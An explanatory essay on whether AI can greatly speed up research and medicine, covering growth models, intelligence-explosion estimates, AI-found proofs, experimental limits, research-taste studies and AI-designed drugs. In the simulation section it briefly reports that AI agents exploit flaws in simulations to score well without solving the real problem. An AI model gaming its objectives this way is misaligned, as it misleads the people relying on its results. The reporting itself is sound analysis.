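Slow tasks hold back each field of research, and slow fields then hold back the economy. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". He notes that health works similarly, because a person needs many organs to work at once. A cure for cancer alone would leave people to die of heart disease or dementia, so a lifespan of 150 years would require progress against nearly all the diseases of old age.

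Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones) and Tonetti estimate how severe this second bottleneck is in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They measure complementarity by the elasticity of substitution, σ, where θ = (σ − 1)/σ. If σ is 0.5, θ is −1. They prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes θ about −2.3 and the bottlenecks stronger than in Benjamin Jones's main example. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

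Software is about 2% of the US economy, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1% if σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. By their estimate, cognitive work that people could do remotely is a third of the economy. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 18% if it is 0.3. Even if 95% of all tasks became infinitely productive, output would only reach about 3.6 times its current level with σ at 0.3. As evidence that σ is low, they point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

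### The debate on explosive growth

These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. In a fuller model, better machines help researchers find new ideas, which lead to machines that can automate more tasks. Some economists think this loop could cause explosive growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and output approaches infinity at a definite date.

Jones and Tonetti simulate this loop using two histories of automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Output in this second case becomes infinite shortly before 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every essential task. If people must keep doing even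 a few of them, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) also concludes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of these bottlenecks are gone.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in this model improve machines at all tasks in the same way. In a real economy, whoever speeds up the slowest task earns the most, so inventors should concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. Coey also doubts that estimates from the last several decades will still apply once AI can search the scientific literature and choose research directions better than people can. He admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

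His point about incentives is good, but a large reward does not guarantee a solution. Drug companies already lose a lot of money for every month a trial is late, yet enrolling patients took longer in 2025 than in 2024. AI would have to find solutions that well-paid people have not found.

Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post, disputes Jones and Tonetti's timing more than their mathematics. They give examples of work that people may keep for several decades, such as caring for a dementia patient through a confused night or rewiring an old building. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical human workers by about 2030, and AI to be more productive than people by then at whichever of these jobs growth requires. The post therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, with energy and other physical inputs as the remaining limits.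 These assumptions would produce explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's model too. The evidence for the assumptions is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests, which may not carry over to physical work.

### Research on AI itself

The loop might start first in AI research, because most of the work takes place on computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at AI companies. In its analysis of what would happen if AI did all of the research, the outcome depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. In the second case, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

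Estimates of r from three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow progress, including the computing power needed for experiments and training runs that can take three months or more. They also say there is no direct evidence about which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

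In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though it has been increasing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction as Benjamin Jones, between how much AI produces at the tasks it can do and how many tasks it can do at all. The paper does not address whether a shortage of computing power could stop the process.

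A very fast loop in software would provide better AI sooner, which would raise both λ and the share of tasks that AI can take over in other fields. But it would not automatically speed up medicine. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could improve quickly at optimizing AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

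### What Jones's model holds fixed

Benjamin Jones's ceilings apply to the speedup in research just after AI improves. The speedup could later become larger or smaller. Evidence from economic growth and computer chips suggests that each further improvement is harder to find, so he expects progress to be faster at first than later. Genewein and colleagues also expect research to get harder, but they think only a strong assumption would support the conclusion that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would make almost no difference.

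The fixed budget has the opposite effect. Progress in the model is proportional to spending, so a society that AI had made richer could double the rate of progress by doubling the budget. This works only while it can get more people and equipment at the same price, which is a reasonable assumption for one laboratory but not for the whole world.

The list of tasks is also fixed. Jones and Tonetti defend a similar choice by treating inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. A cell test that replaces an animal test would be a new way to check whether a drug is toxic. On this view, one good idea can turn a slow task into a fast one, but the formulas don't determine how often that will happen. It depends partly on how many experiments better reasoning can make unnecessary.

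### Amodei's argument from rare discoveries

Amodei thinks AI will often find tools that speed up biology experiments as well as thinking. Nearly all of the rare discoveries behind his forecast are such tools, including better microscopes, cheap genome sequencing and optogenetics, which lets researchers make a nerve cell fire by shining light on it. If AI found many more of them, it would raise the productivity of the equipment that limits the speed-up to 1.44 in Jones's example.

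He gives two further reasons to expect this. Many of the discoveries came from small projects that few people thought promising, so he doubts that money and equipment were the main constraint. Most of the discoveries also did not depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He guesses that scientists who are better at connecting what biologists already know could make hundreds more.

This is the strongest case for a tenfold speed-up, but it relies on a handful of famous successes. The people who made several major discoveries may have had better laboratories as well as better ideas, and hindsight makes a missed connection look easier to spot than it was. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* replies that slow experiments and the complexity of living things also hold back the development of the tools themselves. It argues that easing both constraints would let researchers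 build AI models of cells, which would then make the next CRISPR much easier to invent.

When the AI that Amodei imagines tells people which experiments to run, the manual work they do still counts as a human task in Jones's model. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need either robots that can do most of that work or a great many more technicians.

Past tools have not always affected medicine as this argument would suggest. The cost of genome sequencing fell by several orders of magnitude within a couple of decades, yet Chan and colleagues name drug development among the fields that have needed substantially more research labour just to keep progress at the same rate. Sequencing is one of the most important tools in modern biology, but it did not make drug development ten times faster, though it may have prevented an even worse slowdown and some of its benefits may still be on the way.

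Critics of the bottleneck view correctly reply that nobody has shown that the remaining obstacles are impossible to get around. Jones does not try to show this. His formulas give the speed-up for any share of tasks that AI takes over, including nearly all of them, but they do not predict that share. Amodei's forecast requires AI to get around most of the obstacles within ten years, and nobody has shown that it would do so either.

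## How far can reasoning replace experiments in science?

Mathematicians and many computer scientists can do all of their research by thinking and computing. Biologists, chemists and physicists also have to run experiments, because they cannot work out in advance how every cell, material or particle will behave. Better reasoning could help them learn more from each experiment and skip some. In the earlier example of a ten-year project, experiments and equipment took seven years, so running fewer experiments could save more time than thinking faster.

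### Results that a computer can check

AI settled several famous mathematical problems in the second half of 2026. Researchers checked the proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing arguments precisely enough that a computer can verify every step.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit at some point. In September, OpenAI's AI proved that the speed can grow without limit. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the flow that breaks down as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. A group of AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours, according to an OpenAI account quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Writing the proof in Lean and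 checking it took another 17 hours.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether n variables can each be set to "true" or "false" so that every condition in a list is met. There are 2ⁿ possible settings. The hypothesis held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs at least cⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above 1. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found a faster method on October 16 and that OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time limit than the written paper, but Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that it still refutes the hypothesis. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that Anthropic's AI refuted it too.

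On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function whose zeros are closely tied to the pattern of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read, so people had to rule out a bug in the checker and the possibility that the code proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis.

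The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both a bug in the checking software and a misstated theorem within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. These checkers are unlikely to share a bug, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Two independent tools also confirmed that the theorem matched a statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted.

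AI may not have brought this result forward by much. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians a 900-page draft proof written without AI. They are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

Mathematics moves this fast partly because an AI can test each attempt on the same computers that produced it and use the result in the next attempt. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of a public table with 126 entries, each showing the largest known network for a given limit on the links per point and on the steps between any two points. Researchers replaced records 192 times in 2026 up to October 7, across 80 of the entries. The list of earlier updates is incomplete, so it is uncertain exactly how much the pace has risen.

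Experts may need years to check a new mathematical proof, and AI can increasingly take over this work as well. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that AI has translated a very complex existing proof into a form that a computer can check. No similar program can check whether a new theory of Alzheimer's is true.

### Why laboratory science is slower

Biologists do not know all the rules that a cell follows, whereas mathematicians start from axioms that settle what counts as a proof. According to Asimov Press, researchers cannot reliably predict, without testing it, whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a plant gene. The effects of removing a gene can be just as hard to predict. When scientists deleted an important gene, Akt1, in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth, while the rest appeared entirely normal.

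The experiments are also slow. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, but human cells divide about once a day. Most experiments in molecular biology require copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which takes up to a week.

Some of these times could fall. The bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, faster than *E. coli*, and using it instead might save a day or two per experiment. Methods that copy DNA without living cells might save more. But faster bacteria will not help researchers who need to know how human cells respond to a drug over a month.

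In other fields, such as particle physics, the data needed to settle the main questions do not exist yet. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that facilities such as the Large Hadron Collider take years to build and that many groups compete to use them. To test a new theory, an AI would have to wait for time on an existing machine or help build another.

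### The case that superintelligent AI would need few experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think people greatly overestimate how much the need for experiments would limit such an AI. They accept that even very fast minds would sometimes have to wait for results. But in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that such minds could use their extra thinking to avoid much of the waiting.

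Superintelligent AIs could look for answers in existing data before running new experiments. Einstein's theory of gravity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured, so people had good reason to believe the theory before anyone tested it during the 1919 eclipse. The AIs could also learn from simulations, or replace a slow test with many faster, less reliable ones run at the same time. They could combine several experiments into one and untangle the results afterwards. They might also build living equipment, such as a bacterium that makes many different drugs and follows instructions sent by radio.

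A superintelligent AI that still did not know which of ten theories was right could build a device that works under all ten. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers did this with the first GPS satellites, which had one clock setting that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. Trial and error is also expensive with space probes, so their builders spend years getting them right and fit them with instruments that can run experiments nobody has thought of yet. Software engineers, by contrast, can release a program that does not quite work and fix it later.

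### How well each substitute works

Old data are most useful when someone has measured the right thing precisely. Einstein could check general relativity against Mercury's orbit because astronomers had tracked the planet for decades. Medical records are much less helpful because they mostly show correlations. Patients who take a certain drug may live longer because it works, or because doctors prescribe it to healthier people. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such records can rule out many bad ideas, but argue that scientists cannot reliably use them to predict what will happen under new conditions without further assumptions, which an experiment would have to test.

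Simulation works best when people already know the rules of the system. Robots can learn to move in a simulated world because engineers understand forces and collisions well. A simulated cell would need measurements that biologists do not yet have, since most of their methods capture a cell at only one moment. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents are good at finding flaws in a simulation that let them score well without solving the real problem. The researchers recommend using simulations to filter ideas before testing the best ones.

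Running tests in parallel can save time, but the number of tests rises quickly. Suppose a project has ten steps, each with ten options, and researchers cannot tell which option is best at one step until they have settled the step before. Doing the steps in order takes ten rounds of ten tests, or 100 tests. Testing every combination of options for two steps at a time takes only five rounds, but each round has 100 tests, for a total of 500. Testing all ten steps at once would take ten billion tests. A well-equipped AI could therefore cut the number of rounds substantially, but could rarely reduce it to one unless it already knew which combinations to ignore.

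Repeating a quick test reduces random error, but not an error that every test shares. If each test has an independent random error of size σ, the average of n tests has an error of about σ/√n, so the average of 100 tests is about ten times as precise as one test. But if the tests use cells in a dish, and those cells respond differently from cells in a patient, all 100 results will be wrong in the same way.

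The engineering examples have a similar weakness. Engineers can get a space probe right the first time because they know the laws that govern it and have tested its parts on the ground. Nobody understands the human body that well. A bacterium that could be controlled by radio would be very useful, but developing one would probably take many ordinary experiments.

Yudkowsky and Soares's best historical example is the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years instead of the planned 15 and came in $300 million under its $3 billion budget. The time saved was modest, but researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The example supports the idea that clever people can shorten experiments, but they needed about a decade to develop those improvements.

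These objections show that a superintelligent AI would need some experiments, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept, but they don't show how many. Amodei's view is closer to theirs than it first appears. He thinks researchers cannot avoid a certain number of rounds of experiments, because they cannot learn everything through logic alone, but he expects "a few tries" to be enough for a drug that works well. The practical disagreement is about how many rounds a typical problem needs, for example three or thirty.

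### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is the best example of AI replacing laboratory work. Researchers traditionally found a protein's shape by growing crystals of the protein and studying how they scattered X-rays, which could take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape in minutes from the sequence of the protein's building blocks, so researchers can often skip the measurement.

AlphaFold learned to predict protein structures by training on well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already measured, along with the sequences of many related proteins. Scientists had spent decades trying to calculate structures from the laws of physics, with much less success. AlphaFold therefore avoided millions of future experiments by finding a pattern in existing experimental data, not through intelligence alone.

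Few other questions in biology have data as good as that on protein structures, which is precise, in a standard format and free to use. There is nothing similar for how a human cell changes over a week, or how a tumour responds to each possible combination of drugs. A laboratory could set out to collect such data, and that might be the best use of its first few years with powerful AI.

A superintelligent AI, though, might have found the same pattern as AlphaFold from a tenth of the protein structures, since people can often learn from far fewer examples than a neural network needs. It might also combine data from different fields in ways that a program built for one task cannot. We do not know how far this would go, because nobody can test how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the data biologists already have.

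### Designing new proteins

In November 2026, OpenAI tested whether general-purpose models can design proteins that do not exist in nature. Its *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five target molecules. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in Nature.

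A laboratory therefore still had to find out which designs worked, and about nine in ten did not. But that success rate may be good enough. If each design independently has an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 26 has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. With a 50% chance, it would need to test only five.

The higher rate would save money, since the DNA for one large protein can cost hundreds of dollars. But it would save little time, because the laboratory can test all 26 at once. A project would move much faster only if the designs were good enough for the laboratory to skip a whole round of tests, and binding is just the first property a drug needs.

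### Hurricanes and the limits of prediction

AI has substantially improved hurricane forecasts, even though weather is a chaotic system in which small errors grow quickly. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is on average as accurate three days ahead as earlier models were two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In the 2026 season up to September 6, the model predicted storm paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026).

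An extra day of warning is very useful to people who may have to leave their homes. The extra day also shows that earlier models had not extracted all the information in the available data. But the model learned from records of past weather, and forecasters have to supply new measurements for every forecast.

Better reasoning cannot extend these forecasts indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, estimated that starting measurements ten times as accurate would extend forecasts of day-to-day weather by up to five days. They put the ultimate limit at about two weeks, because tiny disturbances in the air grow so fast that removing them from the starting data extends forecasts very little.

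People can often deal with a chaotic system without predicting it. Engineers cannot forecast every gust an aircraft will meet, but they can build an aircraft that flies safely through nearly all of them. A drug might likewise work reliably even if nobody could predict what each cell in a patient would do.

### How efficiently AI chooses experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured directly whether AI needs fewer experiments than people do. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. A model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one chip, with one experiment at a time.

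The researchers then compared how much computing the models and the experts needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each task, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the same advantage applied to a laboratory, seven years of experiments would take about three. To finish the ten-year project in one year, AI would need to be seven times as efficient in its experiments, even if it did the thinking instantly.

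The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. This suggests that their speed at reaching good solutions is improving more than the solutions themselves.

Two further tests help show whether thinking can replace experiments. In the first, researchers had a slightly older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient, but the result is uncertain enough that there may have been no gain. In the second, models predicted the results of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. They have closed about half the gap between repeating the last score and making the best possible prediction. Even the best possible prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time. If the trend continues, models will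 close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

The models also have weaknesses. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new idea in the 540 model submissions they classified, or in the experts' submissions. When they hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks this could be chance. Scientists usually work without a clear score, so if the drop is real, the main finding may apply less well to other research.

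*rTaste* (2026) found a similar pattern when models proposed small experiments inspired by recent papers. Most of the experiments were sound, but most tested the original paper or extended it in an obvious way, and few opened a new direction. The study did not compare the models with people, who might have done no better on the same task.

Both studies cover research in which experiments are cheap and give results quickly, which is where AI has had the most practice. A biologist may get only a few dozen attempts at a slow experiment in a career, so an AI would have far less feedback from which to learn to choose experiments well.

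### Automated laboratories

Robots could run more experiments by working day and night. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to mix, heat and X-ray powders, and AI to choose another recipe when one fails. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

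Other chemists disputed how many of the A-Lab's claimed successes were real. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the lab had not discovered any new materials. They estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than the software had assumed. The robots were fast, but the software sometimes misidentified what they had made. Better AI might fix such mistakes, since the evidence was already in the X-ray data.

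A fault that no instrument records is harder to fix. The biologist Sam Rodriques, quoted by Asimov Press, describes a project that kept failing because a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket interfered with a reaction. His laboratory took six months to find the cause. A robot would have to notice an oily film in the dish that was not supposed to be there. More cameras and sensors would help, but someone has to guess what is worth measuring.

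Automated laboratories are most useful for standard materials, instruments and procedures. DeBardeleben points out that they help much less in a field that depends on one telescope or a rare event.

### What becomes scarce when ideas are cheap

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all the research a computer can do, ideas, software and analysis would become plentiful. Four things would remain scarce: good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, evidence strong enough to support a claim, and institutions that can take responsibility for a decision. He calls this change the "scarcity inversion". Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind also expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to testing them. For example, AI can already predict millions of new crystals, but chemists still have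 to make them to find out whether they exist and what they can do.

DeBardeleben accepts the objection that better AI would also be better at choosing ideas and judging evidence, but replies that no model can supply a measurement that nobody has made, and that only an institution can provide public authority. His reply is strongest for measurements and weaker for choosing what to study, since *TasteVal* suggests that AI is improving quickly at part of that job. People also partly decide whether an accountable institution is needed, and they could let AI run low-risk experiments without asking permission each time.

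He also warns that several AI models may agree because they learned the same mistake from the same data. If they choose all the experiments, a laboratory could spend years refining a false theory. He recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could prove the main assumptions wrong. This would slow down a programme that was already on the right track, but it could save one built on a false assumption.

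DeBardeleben illustrates the problem with a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. AI agents propose 10,000 candidates, and simulations cut the list to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. Suppose that exactly one of the 40 works, and the researchers cannot tell which. Two tests give them a 5% chance of finding it. If better simulations cut the list to four without losing the right one, the same two tests would give them a 50% chance. Building enough instruments to test 20 of the 40 would also give them a 50% chance.

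## Can AI find cures, and what has it delivered so far?

AI can already design molecules that bind to a chosen protein, often faster than chemists can without it. But about 90% of drug candidates fail in human trials, although nearly all had worked in cells and animals. Finding cures therefore depends more on whether AI can predict which molecules will help patients than on how many it can design.

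### Eroom's law

In the decades before AI, drug research became less efficient even as its tools improved. In 2012 the drug industry analyst Jack Scannell and his co-authors found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. At that rate, a billion dollars produced about a hundredth as many drugs in 2010 as in 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip). Over the same decades, DNA sequencing, the analysis of protein structures and computer-aided drug design all became far more efficient.

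The decline has since stopped. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, Scannell said that the number of drugs per billion dollars has been roughly flat since about 2010. OpenAI still wrote in 2026 that drug development costs double about every nine years, which fits the earlier period better than the present one.

Scannell and his co-authors gave four causes:

- **Better than the Beatles.** A new drug has to improve on all the old ones, most of which are now cheap, so companies move on to harder diseases.
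- **The cautious regulator.** Regulators have tightened the rules after each drug scandal since thalidomide and have rarely loosened them. Scannell now thinks the name is unfair, because regulators reflect what the public expects.
- **Throw money at it.** While profits were high, companies responded to problems by adding staff and money.
- **The brute-force bias.** Researchers overestimated how much molecular biology and the screening of huge chemical libraries would improve a drug's chances in patients.

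AI has most to do with the brute-force bias, which it could either correct or repeat on a larger scale.

### Why a better test beats a bigger search

Predictive validity is how well a result in a cell, animal or computer model forecasts the result in patients. One way to measure it is the correlation, ρ, between a compound's score in the test and its benefit in people. ρ is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

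Suppose a company tests n compounds and picks the one with the highest score. If scores and benefits both follow a bell curve, the expected benefit of the chosen compound is ρ × m(n) standard deviations above the average, where m(n) is the average highest value among n random draws from a standard bell curve. m(n) grows slowly, from 2.51 for 100 compounds to 3.85 for 10,000 and 4.86 for a million. The table shows the expected benefit for three tests.

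| Correlation with benefit in patients | 100 compounds | 10,000 compounds | 1,000,000 compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 2.31 | 2.92 |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing a million compounds instead of 10,000 raises the expected benefit from 1.54 to 1.95. Raising the correlation to 0.5 gives almost the same result, 1.93, with a hundredth of the tests. Matching a correlation of 0.6 with the old method would require the company to test about 150 million compounds. Lubroth summarises Scannell's finding similarly, saying that a gain of 0.1 in the correlation can be worth as much as a hundredfold increase in screening, and Scannell broadly agrees. In smaller searches, it takes a larger gain in the correlation to match a hundredfold increase in tests. Going from 100 compounds to 10,000 is worth as much as raising the correlation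 from 0.4 to about 0.61.

Better tests also reduce the number of human trials needed. Suppose ten of a company's 100 candidate drugs would work in patients, and an animal test passes eight of those ten along with 45 of the 90 that would not work. The company then has to run human trials on 53 drugs to find the eight good ones. A test that passed the same eight but only 18 of the bad ones would cut the number of trials to 26.

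Scannell thinks most people did not realise how much a small improvement in a disease model was worth, although drug companies have always known that good models are better than bad ones. The incentives to improve models are also poor. A company that pays for a better model of cancer may lose its advantage once it publishes early trial results, because competitors can then pursue the same target. Staff who admit that their animal model is bad may have their project cancelled. In universities, an exciting false result can do more for a career than years of checking whether a diseased mouse resembles a human patient.

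Sometimes the industry replaced informative tests with faster ones. In the early 1970s, chemists working with the pharmacologist James Black tested some possible drugs for excess stomach acid in live animals. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but the same test showed how strong a drug was, how the body handled it and what side effects it had. By the 1990s, many companies instead began by searching for the compounds that bound most tightly to a single protein. These compounds were often so poor in other respects that chemists could not fix them later.

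Scannell thinks some of the first AI drug companies repeated this mistake by choosing tests that were easy to automate. He says that training AI on data from a poor model only produces wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that start with human data or realistic models and then use AI to learn more from them, although he advises several of these companies.

Combining different models may also help. Repeating one test does not remove an error that every repetition shares, as the earlier example of cells in a dish showed. But if tests in mice, pigs and monkeys give wrong results for different reasons, a drug that works in all three species is more likely to work in people. Scannell says he co-founded his company, Etheros, because one group of compounds had protected nerve cells in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies across four species. The compounds have not yet been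 shown to work in people.

### Results in human trials

Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting medicines have got beyond Phase II (Primack and Rychlewski, *AI is not yet driving drug development*, 2026). Insilico Medicine, one of the most productive of these companies, had permission to begin human trials for 13 of its programmes by April 2026, according to its announcement *Insilico's Rentosertib Inhalation Solution Receives IND Clearance* (2026). That count measures the company's output of drug candidates and doesn't show how many of them work.

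Jayatunga and colleagues made an early count of trial results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Between 80 and 90% of AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual industry rate. In Phase II about 40% had succeeded, which is close to normal.

Chemists can partly predict a molecule's safety from its structure and from data on similar molecules, so it makes sense that AI would help in Phase I. Success in Phase II depends on whether acting on the target helps patients, and there is much less data on that. AI companies may also have favoured well-understood targets, which tend to be safer, and this would explain some of their success in Phase I.

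The Phase II sample had only ten drugs, of which four succeeded. With so few drugs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so AI could have raised the rate by half or cut it by half.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's drug rentosertib is the clearest test so far, because the company used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Patients typically survive three to four years, and existing drugs slow the disease but do not stop it.

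Insilico's software searched biological data, scientific papers and grant records for proteins involved in both fibrosis and ageing, and ranked one called TNIK first. Researchers had already studied TNIK as a target for cancer drugs, as the team explains in *AI Meets IPF* (Springer Nature Communities), so the discovery was its role in fibrosis.

After researchers worked out the structure of one region of TNIK, a second AI system generated molecules to block the protein, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. The molecules could form hydrogen bonds with that region, and each had a water-repelling part to fill a deep pocket in the protein. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that choosing the target and finding a candidate took about 18 months, and that a Phase I trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the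 drug safe enough for further testing.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the Phase IIa trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose (95% confidence interval for the change, 11 to 186 ml) and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 patients on placebo (−116 to 76 ml).

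This is encouraging, since patients with the disease normally lose lung capacity. But the benefit has to be judged by the difference between the groups, which is much less certain. The averages differ by about 119 ml, and a rough calculation from the published intervals gives a range for that difference from slightly below zero to about 245 ml, so the benefit could still be due to chance.

Serious adverse events were also more common at the highest dose, affecting seven of the 18 patients compared with three of the 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Xu and colleagues describe the serious events that doctors attributed to treatment as rare and similar across the groups. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

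A much larger trial should settle most of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in Phase III. The trial will enrol 320 people at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks, and its main endpoint is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity. No regulator has approved the drug yet, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well, which means 2029 or 2030.

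Insilico says that with AI it now takes an average of 13 months to find a candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years, a saving of perhaps one and a half to three years. The last patient finished the Phase IIa trial in August 2024, and the first patient entered Phase III about two years later. That gap was longer than AI and the company's chemists had needed to find the target and the drug.

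### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

In 2025 AJMC reported that no AI-discovered drug had made it through Phase III. In late 2026 the Free Press Journal's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease* likewise reported that no AI-designed drug was in full clinical use. Whether such statements are true depends on how much of the work AI has to do for a drug to count as AI-discovered or AI-designed.

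Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is a borderline case. The American company Nimbus Therapeutics developed it with software from Schrödinger that uses the laws of physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Machine learning then extended these calculations to many more molecules. The Japanese company Takeda bought it in 2023 and reported in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two Phase III trials.

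Zasocitinib's success in Phase III counts as a success for AI drug discovery if a drug only has to be designed with the help of machine learning, but not if AI also has to find the target. The drug's target, a protein called TYK2 that carries immune signals, was already well known, and another company was already selling a psoriasis drug that acts on it. This prior knowledge made success more likely, and is a reason not to treat the result as evidence that AI can find cures for diseases nobody understands.

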